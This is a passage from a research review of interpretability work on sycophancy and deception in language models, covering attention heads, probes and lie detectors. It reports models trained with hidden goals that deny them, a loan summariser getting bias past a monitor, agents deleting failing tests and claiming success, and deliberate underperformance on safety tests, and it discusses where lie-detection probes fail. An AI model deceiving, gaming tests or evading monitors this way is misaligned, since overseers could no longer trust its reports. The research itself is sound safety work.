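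These results show that sycophantic agreement is more than a general tendency to say yes, but they don't require a dedicated representation of sycophancy. Suppose the model represents agreeing with the user as a vector a, and giving a true answer as a vector t at right angles to it. Sycophantic agreement is then a − t, genuine agreement is a + t, and the cosine between them is

(|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²).

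In early layers, where the model hasn't yet computed what is true, t is close to zero and the cosine is close to 1. Once t is as long as a, the cosine is 0. Steering with a − t would also be selective. When the user is wrong, both a and −t push the model towards the user's answer. When the user is right, −t pushes away from that answer and roughly cancels a. Buchan's direction came from agreement and disagreement alone, so on this account it would consist mostly of a, which may be why it also reduced agreement with true statements. Vennemeyer and colleagues themselves leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

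### Where the user's opinion takes effect

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer. The models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average. This figure includes questions they would have got wrong anyway, where following the user may be a reasonable guess. Describing the user as a beginner or an expert changed any one model's rate by at most 4.4 percentage points, but models agreed more often when the wrong answer was introduced with "I believe" than with "they believe".

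The researchers used the logit lens to see at which layer the opinion took effect. It applies the model's output weights to the residual stream at each layer, which gives the answer the model would choose if it stopped there. In Llama-3.1-8B, the runs with and without an opinion looked alike in the early layers, but by about layer 19 the user's answer was clearly ahead in the runs with an opinion.

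The paper describes this as late layers overriding what the model has learned. Its results fit that description poorly, because when the user gave an opinion, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer at any layer. The opinion seems to have prevented that preference from forming. Swapping activations between the two kinds of run could reduce or induce sycophancy. But in Llama the researchers swapped them at the last layer, after nearly all the computation, so the result reveals little about how the opinion came to affect that layer.

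A more detailed account comes from Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly by itself and wrongly once the user suggested a wrong answer. They compared three prompts:

- the question with no opinion, which the model answers correctly, say with (D)
- the same question with the user favouring (B), after which the model answers (B)
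- the question with no opinion but with labels B and D swapped, so that (B) is now correct

The model answers (B) to both altered prompts, but only one contains an opinion. Parts of the model that just retrieve an answer should therefore matter in both prompts, while parts that carry the opinion should matter only in the one with the opinion.

The researchers patched the last token's residual stream from the original run into each of the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, this restored the original answer only from layer 17 onwards in the relabelled run, but began to restore it around layer 12 in the opinion run. Information about the user's opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer. By patching single heads, they found some early heads that mattered only when the user gave an opinion, and some later ones that mattered in both cases. Disabling a few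 of the early "opinion heads" removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, more heads were involved.

Chen and colleagues also varied how the user applied pressure. The table compares the early heads' effects under each type of pressure with their effects when the user names a wrong option.

| User's message | Correlation | Top ten heads in common |
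|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer to a question without options | 0.85 | 8 |
| Rejects the model's first answer and proposes another | 0.73 | 8 |
| Describes the wrong answer without using its words | 0.86 | 8 |
| Asks "Are you sure?" and proposes nothing | 0.27 | 4 |

This result is a strong counterexample to the idea that circuit analysis can't handle sycophancy. The heads have a specific role, the relabelled prompt shows that they don't merely output the letter B, and most of them keep their role when the wording changes. It also supports Buchan's suggestion that single heads allow more selective interventions, although the experiments didn't include users who were right. Disabling the opinion heads should do little harm in those cases, since the model would fall back on its own answer and still agree with the user.

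The model could still be using the user's opinion as evidence about the answer rather than agreeing to please the user. But a model that did so should give an expert's opinion more weight than a beginner's, and the seven models hardly did.

### Heads that respond to false claims

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examines whether a sycophantic model detects the user's mistake. The study covers twelve open models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, plus an updated version of one of them. It uses two kinds of trivia prompts. In one, the user states an answer and asks, "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judges whether an isolated statement is true or false.

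For each attention head, Pandey measured how much its average output at the last token changed between right and wrong answers:

importance = ‖(average output, wrong answer) − (average output, right answer)‖

He ranked the heads separately for each of the two kinds of prompt, using different questions for each, and compared the top of the two lists. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the lists shared 40% to 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%. A third list, from prompts that told the model to lie, shared 25% to 74% of its heads with the sycophancy list in the seven models tested.

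Pandey then used path patching to compare the connections. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on sycophancy had a correlation of 0.993 with their effects on judging isolated statements. In Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, the correlations among the three tasks were between 0.988 and 0.995.

Setting the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised the model's agreement with users who were wrong from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on isolated statements went from 69% to 70%. In this model, the shared heads help it resist agreeing with users who are wrong. Calling them a sycophancy circuit is a little misleading, since sycophancy increases without them. The steady accuracy is puzzling if the model uses these heads to detect falsehood, and it suggests that other parts can judge isolated statements on their own.

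The heads' effect varies between models. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the shared heads *reduced* sycophantic agreement by 61 percentage points. Pandey ranked heads by patching them one at a time. The top 15 for each of the two tasks shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The heads also failed the necessity test in the largest models tested. Replacing their outputs with averages gave a necessity score of 12.9% in Mistral-7B, against 0.5% for random heads, but −5.2% and −20.1% in two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, which is plausible given the backup heads in the name-copying circuit, but the scores would be similar if other heads normally produced most of the behavior. Patching the shared heads into corrupted runs of these models restored about 13% of the difference from the clean runs, which is well above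 the result for random heads but far short of a complete circuit.

The label "sycophancy" has a more basic problem, because the ranking compares users who are wrong with users who are right, regardless of whether the model agrees with them. Chen and colleagues object that heads found this way probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion. One of Pandey's control experiments supports this objection. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap stayed at 13 of 15 with another task that involved judging correctness, and fell to 5 with a task that didn't. The study therefore gives good evidence that models reuse heads to judge claims in different settings, but much weaker evidence about what makes a model give in to a user.

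### Shared heads and separate directions

Pandey also tested contested opinions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, where there is no factual error for the model to detect. In five models, many of the same heads again ranked near the top, but the direction for agreeing with opinions was almost at right angles to the one for factual errors, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14.

Both findings can be true because a head's output is a vector, and the ranking uses only its length. Suppose a head's output changes by (3, 0) on factual questions and by (0, 3) on opinions. Both changes have length 3, so the same head ranks equally high on both lists, but the changes are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.

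If two behaviours share heads, disabling those heads may affect both, while if they share a direction, a probe or steering vector made for one should work on the other. Shared heads, such as GPT-2's name mover head, are also weaker evidence of a common mechanism than a shared direction, because a model has a limited number of heads to use for all its tasks.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared the directions for two ways a model gives in when a user pushes back: accepting a false claim it had just corrected, and endorsing an opinion on which it had been neutral. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. Consistent with this, steering with either vector worked on both kinds of sycophancy in Gemma, whereas in Llama each vector worked much better on its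 own kind.

Pandey's opinion result may conflict less with Baez and colleagues' Gemma-3 result than it appears to. Pandey took activations from the end of the prompt, while Baez and colleagues took them from the end of the reply, after the model had already written something like "you're right". Activations at the end of two replies that concede a point could be similar even if the model reached those replies differently.

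| Comparison | Heads | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| User's false claim and isolated false statement (Pandey) | 40–87% of top heads shared | Average cosine 0.43–0.81 for the top 20 heads |
| Factual errors and contested opinions (Pandey) | Overlap far above chance | Cosine below 0.14 in size |
| Accepting false claims and endorsing opinions (Baez and colleagues) | Not measured | 0.84 in Gemma, −0.11 in Llama |
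| False and true agreement (Vennemeyer and colleagues) | Not measured | 0.99 early, 0.07 by layer 25 |
| Stated opinion and "Are you sure?" (Chen and colleagues) | 4 of the top 10 shared | Not measured |

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by motive instead. They gave a Gemma-2 model 948 situations involving social pressure, with instructions to be warm, seek approval or avoid conflict. A classifier given only the replies identified the condition 57.8% of the time, but the model's activations separated the conditions perfectly. The three modes used largely the same attention heads. Adding the relevant activation directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change for approval-seeking and 86% for warmth, but only 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing them from a sycophantic run changed its output by less than 7%.

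Different instructions would produce different activations even if the motives were only labels. Jain and colleagues partly address this problem by using situations alone to create the pressure, and a probe still identified the mode 96.7% of the time. But those situations also differ in wording, so the probe may be detecting the kind of pressure in the prompt, which is easier to establish than a motive in the model.

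Whether sycophancy is one thing depends on the model and on what is being compared. Researchers have managed to steer false agreement and praise separately in every model where they have tried. A user's stated opinion and a bare "Are you sure?" mostly act through different attention heads. Someone who finds a circuit for one of these has no good reason to call it the sycophancy circuit.

### From a registered error to knowing agreement

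Pandey concludes that sycophantic models register the user's error and agree anyway. He uses "lying" for an internal signal that distinguishes true from false assertions, and says he makes no claim about intent. The word "know" in the paper's title needs the same caution.

The error signal has to be present when the model agrees with the user. Gemma-2-2B agreed with only 28% of the users who were wrong, so a signal averaged over all of them could come mainly from the cases where it corrected the user. Qwen3-8B is a better test because it agreed with every wrong user in the set used for the interventions. A probe trained to tell wrong users from right ones in this model also worked on isolated statements, ranking a random false statement above a random true one 85% of the time. So the model seems to hold some information about the error even when it agrees. But Qwen3-8B was only 50% accurate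 when judging isolated statements itself, so it is unclear whether it could use that information even without a user to agree with.

Pandey also used the logit lens to look for models that work out the right answer and then abandon it. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap between runs where the model resisted and runs where it gave in was largest before the final layer and then shrank. But this gap can't show that the sycophantic runs ever favoured the right answer, because it would also appear if only the resisting runs did. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was largest at the final layer, so there was no sign of a late reversal.

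The multiple-choice studies also give evidence against a late reversal, since the user's opinion arrives before the model retrieves an answer and no strong preference for the correct one forms. This doesn't contradict Pandey, because the tasks differ. A model may register that something is wrong with a user's claim when it has to judge that claim, but may never retrieve the right answer when it has to choose an option.

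The best evidence that a model gives in to a user while knowing the right answer might come from cases where the model answers correctly and the user asks, "Are you sure?" Chen and colleagues found attention heads that strongly encode the correct answer just as the model abandons it. They think these heads suppress that answer. However, the model had already written it in its first reply, so the heads could be copying it from the conversation.

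Finally, "anyway" implies that the model had enough information to disagree and something else outweighed it. The experiment on Gemma-2-2B shows that the shared heads help the model disagree. A simpler explanation is that their signal was too weak on the questions it answered sycophantically, in which case some of the sycophancy would reflect uncertainty. Researchers could test this by asking each question neutrally to measure the model's confidence, then checking whether, at similar confidence, the signal is as strong when the model answers sycophantically as when it disagrees.

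The evidence counts against the view that sycophantic models have no trace of the user's mistake. In the Istanbul example, it makes the mistaken model less likely. But it can't distinguish the agreeable model from the strategic one, which would also have to aim to make the user believe something false.

Training can reduce sycophancy without removing the signal. Agreement with wrong users fell from 39% in Llama-3.1-70B to 3.5% in its successor, Llama-3.3-70B, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. When Pandey trained Mistral-7B to disagree with wrong users, its sycophancy rate fell from 28% to 2%, but a probe trained on sycophancy prompts still worked almost as well on isolated statements.

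### Whether less sycophancy means more refusal

If sycophancy leads a model to help with harmful requests, making it less sycophantic should make it refuse more. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* by fine-tuning three Qwen3.5 models on a mixture of sycophantic replies and ordinary instructions. In some runs, they added a sparse autoencoder feature for sycophancy to the model's activations throughout training and removed it afterwards. Because the added feature already supplies sycophancy, training should build less of it into the weights.

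The method worked for sycophancy but not for direct refusal. The table gives changes in percentage points relative to ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

| Model | Sycophancy | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | −43.0 | −7.1 |
| 35B-A3B | −53.5 | +1.7 |

Adding random features sometimes improved refusal by as much or more.

The researchers then added a sentence to each harmful request that urged the model to comply by appealing to praise, trust or disappointment. Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic replies had lowered refusal of these requests by 7.8 to 27.7 points. In the selected models, training with the added feature recovered more than half of this loss at 9B and about 95% at 35B-A3B. The 2B model refused more often than it had before any fine-tuning, but that result came from a revised, exploratory training recipe.

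These results suggest that refusing a plain request and resisting social pressure depend on partly different things. The results mainly concern models that researchers had just trained to flatter, so they show how to limit the damage from that training more clearly than how to improve an ordinary chat model. Wang, Zou and Wu also note that they didn't measure whether the models recognised the requests as harmful. The idea that a model knows a request is harmful but helps in order to please therefore remains a hypothesis.

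### Sycophancy without a right answer

Most of the clearest results above depend on questions with known answers, which make part of sycophancy close to an algorithmic task. Much of the flattery people meet in practice involves questions without known answers, as when someone describes a quarrel with a friend or a plan to quit their job and the model tells them what they hope to hear.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) calls this social sycophancy and defines it as excessive preservation of the user's "face", a sociological term for the self-image a person wants others to accept. A model can do this by affirming the user's actions or by avoiding criticism the user needs. The paper measures excess by comparing models with people who answered the same requests for advice, and finds that models preserve face far more often.

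*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) makes a similar comparison. On general requests for personal advice, models endorsed the user's actions 47% more often than people did. When an online community had voted that the user was in the wrong, models said the user wasn't at fault 51% of the time.

Another approach is to ask raters how sycophantic a reply seems. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) develops a questionnaire that works with human and automated raters, and tests it on models instructed to be highly sycophantic. Of the scale's three components, people responded well to excitement but not to obsequiousness. Sycophancy was linked to perceived empathy, so a circuit found with such ratings might partly be a circuit for warmth.

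Comparisons with people show that models are too approving on average, but not which replies are sycophantic. If people endorse 40 plans out of 100 and a model endorses 59, at least 19 of the model's endorsements conflict with human judgement, but the totals don't identify which ones. Researchers need to know this to choose the clean and corrupted runs for a circuit search. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu avoided the problem by instructing a model to flatter and using another model's ratings, but this limited their study to flattery on request.

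Two-sided testing can partly substitute for a known correct answer. A researcher can describe the same quarrel from each person's point of view and check whether the model tells each of them that the other is entirely to blame. If it does, at least one of those answers must be wrong, even if nobody can say which. But the two descriptions would differ by far more than one word, so patching between them would pick up many differences unrelated to sycophancy.

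## Deception: why examples are hard to label and mechanisms hard to find

Smith and Chughtai regard the lack of confidently labelled examples as the main obstacle to detecting deception. They limit the claim to strategic deception because a strategic deceiver might notice that it is being measured and behave well until the measurement ends. By contrast, developers can measure flattery from a model's replies and then train it away.

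### From the stick insect to the poker player

Smith and Chughtai adapt a scale of deception from research on animals, with passive deception at the bottom. A stick insect, for example, fools predators by looking like a twig, and it can't choose to stop.

Conditioned deception depends on the situation but doesn't require any idea of what others think. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. The owner could test this by looking sceptical. If the dog carries on as before, habit is the better explanation.

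In tactical deception, the deceiver acts because they expect to affect someone else's beliefs. A poker player bluffs because they expect the opponent to infer a strong hand and fold. If they thought the opponent would call anyway, they wouldn't bluff.

A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably showing conditioned deception, since it has learned a response to a name and needn't have any goal about what Alice believes. A model that fails a test because it reasons that a low score will get it deployed is showing tactical deception. Both might give the same wrong answer, but a circuit search would presumably find a circuit that detects the name in the first model and a far more complex mechanism in the second. Testing a deception detector on a mixture of the two could also be misleading, because a perfect detector of tactical deception might miss every conditioned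 case and get a mediocre score.

### Reflex, role-play or changed belief

It is often hard to tell whether a model's deceptive behaviour is a strategy or a habit. Smith and Chughtai discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy, which decides from the summaries. The training rewards the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The model learns to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which gets the bias past the monitor. It may have planned this, or training may have left it with a habit of harsher wording. Smith and Chughtai lean towards habit because the training was so narrow. In either case, a circuit search would find a path from nationality to wording. The two explanations differ in whether that path involves any representation of the monitor.

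Role-play also makes deception hard to label. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, makes the model a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House. After an incident that only the agent knows about, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, and added stage directions about its posture and steady gaze. MASK would count this as dishonest, but an author who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying to the reader. When Smith and Chughtai asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, most rated them much less plausible than prompts from real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Asking the question draws attention to the artificiality, though, so a model may not consider it while playing along. Acting and sincerity may also be hard to separate in language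 models, since the helpful assistant is itself a character that they learn in training.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and Chughtai told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Researchers who knew that Gemini normally names Google as its maker would label its new answer a lie. But it was very hard to talk Gemini out of the new identity. Telling it that it could stop role-playing nearly always made it drop a MASK character, and also worked when the prompt had said "Pretend you are Qwen". It didn't work when the prompt had simply stated that Gemini was Qwen. If Gemini had only been obeying its system prompt, it should have been just as hard to talk out of the identity when told to pretend, so Smith and Chughtai conclude that the plain statement had changed its belief.

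Even the right answer to a question can be in doubt. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025 to test lie detectors, includes questions from a test of hazardous knowledge. The user says that a correct answer will help them build a weapon, and a reply is labelled a lie if the model knows the answer but gives a wrong one. For *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving had another model check the official answers for one set of replies. That model disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest, so some of the supposed lies may have been correct answers. In an earlier version of the same test, Smith and Chughtai found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately trying to disrupt their plan, which defeats the purpose of lying.

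### Why beliefs are easier to infer in animals

Much of this trouble comes from a gap in the usual way of working out what others think. Beliefs, desires and actions constrain one another, so an observer who knows two can often infer the third. If a dog wants food and sneaks into the kitchen when everyone leaves, it probably believes there is food there. An observer can usually guess what an animal wants, because most animals want to eat, escape, fight or mate.

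Nobody has a comparable list for language models. Smith and Chughtai compare saying that a model wants to reduce its training loss to saying that animals want to maximise their genetic fitness. Both statements describe what shaped the behaviour, which need not be anything the model or animal thinks about. A model's beliefs are also harder to identify, because a line in the prompt can change them or start a role-play.

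A model's actions are also less informative than a person's. Often the best evidence that someone is lying is that their actions contradict their words. A chat model only produces text, so a researcher who finds a contradiction has two statements and no obvious way to tell which one the model believes. Agents that edit files and run programs provide more evidence. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests pass, the deletion is good evidence that it had detected the failure, though it may have learned this behavior as a reflex.

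### Five workarounds

Smith and Chughtai consider five ways around these problems and think each is useful but incomplete. The most popular is to look for known falsehoods, which are statements the model believes are false, whatever its reasons for stating them. These are much easier to produce than strategic deception, and a model must be able to state them to deceive strategically. But each labelling problem has a counterpart for known falsehoods. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may have no relevant belief, it is unclear whether lines of fiction count as falsehoods, and a prompt can still change what the model believes.

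Another way to label examples is to use the chain of thought. When a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear, and Smith and Chughtai accept this method for current models. But it labels all silent deception as honest. A detector that responds only to written talk of deceiving would get a perfect score, and nobody could tell from these labels that it misses silent deception. Future models may be able to do more of their planning without writing it down.

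Researchers can also fine-tune a belief into a model, for example by training it on many invented documents that treat a claim as true. They still have to check whether the model believes the claim, which is the problem they started with. If they have also trained the model to hide the belief, they can't just ask, but they can look for side effects. Cooney and colleagues trained models to treat the user as a woman, or as a man, and to deny having any idea of the user's gender. They then gave the models tasks such as translating a first-person sentence into French, where the grammar may reveal the speaker's gender. Their models based on Qwen 3.6 27B used the trained gender in 78% of such cases. An older model that was supposed to believe the user was female assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues also reviewed seven families of earlier trained models and found limited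 evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

Verifying examples of deception is partly circular. To show that a model believes one thing while saying another, researchers need a method that exposes the lie, so their test set contains only lies that someone could already detect in at least one setting.

A fourth option is to study deception that arises by itself, for instance when agents cheat on their tasks. The agent's actions are informative, but they have more possible explanations in an uncontrolled setting, and many cases may be reflexes that training happened to reward. The last option is to train a detector on simple lies and hope that it works on strategic ones. Smith and Chughtai point out that nobody can show this has worked without examples of strategic deception, though they don't claim it will fail. A developer would want that evidence before halting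 a deployment because of a detector.

### What lies would need to have in common

Even with perfect labels, a detector trained on some lies can recognise others only if they have something in common. In people, the common element may be stress, which accompanies lying often enough to help an interrogator, though people can also lie calmly. For complex deception in today's models, it is mostly written planning. Detection would again be easiest if a single feature were active whenever the model deceived.

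At the other extreme, Smith and Chughtai imagine a huge lookup table that stores a reply for every prompt. Some replies might be strategic lies, judged by behaviour. But each reply is a separate entry, so studying the inside of the table could never help anyone predict which other entries are lies.

A search process, like the one in Angelou and Smith's chess example, is a less artificial case. It can produce a pattern that no part of the program represents. If deception worked this way, the circuit for deception might be the model's general machinery for choosing what to write. Smith and Chughtai don't think current language models work quite like this. By default, they expect simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms.

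### Probes trained on instructed lies

The main evidence on what lies have in common comes from probes. A linear probe turns an internal vector h into a probability that the reply is deceptive:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Researchers fit the probe's weights w and offset b to labelled examples. They usually report the AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random deceptive reply a higher score than a random honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a lower value means the probe tends to score honest replies above deceptive ones.

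In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained several probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, including one trained on factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they tested the probes on cases where the model hid insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests, and simple logistic regression, the formula above, did best. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while falsely flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in how the released code set the threshold. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive replies in a role-play test. Cooney and colleagues also report that on Liars' Bench, both this kind of probe and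 an older method based on the model's answers to unrelated questions performed close to chance in many settings.

A probe trained on lies that a model was instructed to tell may detect only the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this by inserting replies that made no claim about the matter in question, so that the model lied no more under one instruction than under the other. Probes could still tell the instructions apart. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) split the results of a detector that had high overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on two Llama models. The detector scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on lies that followed an instruction, but only between 0.53 and 0.72 on lies that the models told without one. The overall scores did not show this gap because fewer than a tenth of the lies were spontaneous.

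A probe meant to detect honesty can also end up detecting obedience. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers models gave as personas who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, with those they gave as ordinary assistants. At first the false answers came with a persona prompt and the true ones with an assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the same persona prompt. In a separate test, they asked sums such as 7 + 6 and told the model to put the answer in square brackets. Only the wrong answer followed this instruction. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means the probe ranks every true answer above every false one.

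| How researchers trained the probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | True answer breaks a formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| "Did you lie?" after each reply | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Paired true and false replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe, including forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

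The persona results depend partly on how von Klinski and colleagues define a lie. They count any statement that contradicts what the default assistant believes, even when the model is playing a role. If the model has sincerely adopted the physician's beliefs, a good detector of deception arguably shouldn't react. This objection doesn't apply to the formatting test, which involves no persona, and there the older probes in the table still mostly ranked a wrong sum as more truthful than a right one. The new probe's perfect score on that test is less impressive than it looks, since the researchers chose its training data to separate truth from obedience. But it also did best on the personas, which weren't in its training data.

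### One direction for truth or several

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that some directions in a model track truth in general, some track it in only one domain, and others fall in between. They wrote or adapted true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one type worked well on the others and on most existing honesty tests, but did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

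A single probe trained on every type, including sycophancy, did about as well as the best specialised probes. This shows that one direction can separate truth from falsehood in all the domains tested, but not that they share a mechanism. Suppose factual lies shift an internal vector by (1, 0) and sycophantic lies shift it by (0, 1). A probe with weights (1, 1) detects both, even if different parts of the model produce them. Joint training also needs examples of each type, and Ying and colleagues warn that the probe might still miss a new kind of deception.

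They also found a better way to compare directions. The ordinary cosine treats all internal dimensions alike, but activations vary a lot along some and hardly at all along others. Their version weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Two probes with directions a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. If the activations have a variance of 9 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, the cosine weighted by these variances is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, and the probes will mostly agree. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Low ordinary cosines between directions for sycophancy or refusal may therefore make the directions look more different than they are in practice.

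Sycophancy remained an outlier, and chat training seems to contribute to this. Probes trained on the factual, logical, fictional and definitional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The labels could also partly explain the low scores. Ying and colleagues counted an answer as a sycophantic lie if the model changed its original answer to match that of a user with a relevant doctorate. A model that defers to an expert may have changed its mind, and this model deferred more often when it was less confident. A probe trained on these cases could still detect whether the answer was the model's original one, so some trace of the original answer remained.

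In another of their tests, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the researchers count a true statement as the lie. A probe trained on these labels scored 0.28 on ordinary statements. Swapping the labels would make that 0.72, so the probe had apparently learned something about truth. Whether this is a failure depends on whether someone who promises to lie and then tells the truth has lied.

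### Lies about hidden goals

Instructed lies may be poor models of the lies that matter most, those a system might tell about goals it acquired in training. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models with hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations in answers about AI safety or deliberately getting maths questions wrong when the user writes in English. The models acknowledge the behaviour in their reasoning but deny it in their replies. The researchers kept only cases where the reasoning showed that the model believed it had the behaviour. They compared four detectors using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared.

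| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Another model reading the reasoning | not compared here | 0.82 |

The model that read the reasoning had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed. The probes did better than these figures suggest. Both still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so part of the problem was that the threshold had been set on ordinary replies and no longer fitted. When the researchers produced the gender secret by instruction instead of training, the "Did you lie?" probe still reached 0.85. Training apparently changed how the model represented the lie, or whether the model represented it as a lie at all.

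Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of the same models and one of their own. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, nearly all written by other models, and some of the probes combined information from several layers and many tokens. Most of the false statements contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so labelling them doesn't require guessing what a model believes. The AUROC for detecting false denials of a hidden goal was 0.90 to 1.00 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 for the one that fails at maths.

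When the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer, their own model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. It behaves normally for free users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers, at a false-alarm rate of about 2%, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character who talks to free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the denial is sincere, but an auditor who tested only the free version would miss a goal that the same network pursues with enterprise customers. The maths model may be a similar case, since its AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour.

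These are the most encouraging results so far on lies that nobody could identify from the text alone. They do not yet show that a probe can find something that asking the model wouldn't reveal. The researchers also simply asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most complex probe. Self-reports are less reliable in some other models. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, which many earlier studies used, wrongly answered yes to 4 of 22 questions about its training and aims, including whether it had a hidden objective.

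### Catching agents in the act

Labels are easier to defend when an agent does something. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do a harmful side task as well. After each step, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the inserted answers "Yes" and "No". The agent hadn't chosen either answer, so the method tests whether the model represents a denial as false, even if it never tried to deceive anyone. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions without its reasoning. Like the early probe results, these concern misbehaviour that someone had instructed.

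A detector with a high AUROC can still be unfit for daily use. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsification by agents. The probe caught 56.8% of the bad runs with false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with false alarms on 1%. Suppose a detector catches 57% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest replies, and one reply in a thousand is a lie. In 100,000 replies, it will catch 57 lies and raise 1,998 false alarms, so only about one flag in 36 will be correct.

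That probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it replayed runs by a different model, Gemini. It detected something GLM-4.7-Flash represented in the text that goes with falsification, not what Gemini believed. That may be enough to catch misconduct, but it is no evidence of a deception mechanism in Gemini.

### What a falsehood detector leaves out

Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately aim at the narrower target of known falsehoods. In their definition, a reply qualifies if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes is false in that context. They accept three kinds of evidence for the belief:

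- The conversation itself clearly supports it, as when a tool has just returned the relevant fact.
- The model gives a different answer once the researchers remove whatever was pressing it to say something else.
- The model could only have done well in training by absorbing the fact.

Labeling examples by whether the model states a known falsehood avoids having to prove an intention to mislead, and for many simple facts it gives labels that few people would dispute. The definition still depends on belief, so a model that thinks Istanbul is the capital of Turkey and says "Ankara" counts as stating a known falsehood, even though its answer is correct.

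The definition excludes misleading with true statements. An agent that runs only the tests it expects to pass can truthfully report that every test it ran passed. As a rough indication of how much this matters, the share of bad runs caught at the 2% false-alarm rate fell from 56.8% to 35.9% when *AgentDecept* added concealment and equivocation to falsification. A follow-up question can sometimes force the agent to admit an omission or say something false, but the auditor has to think to ask, for example, whether it left out any tests.

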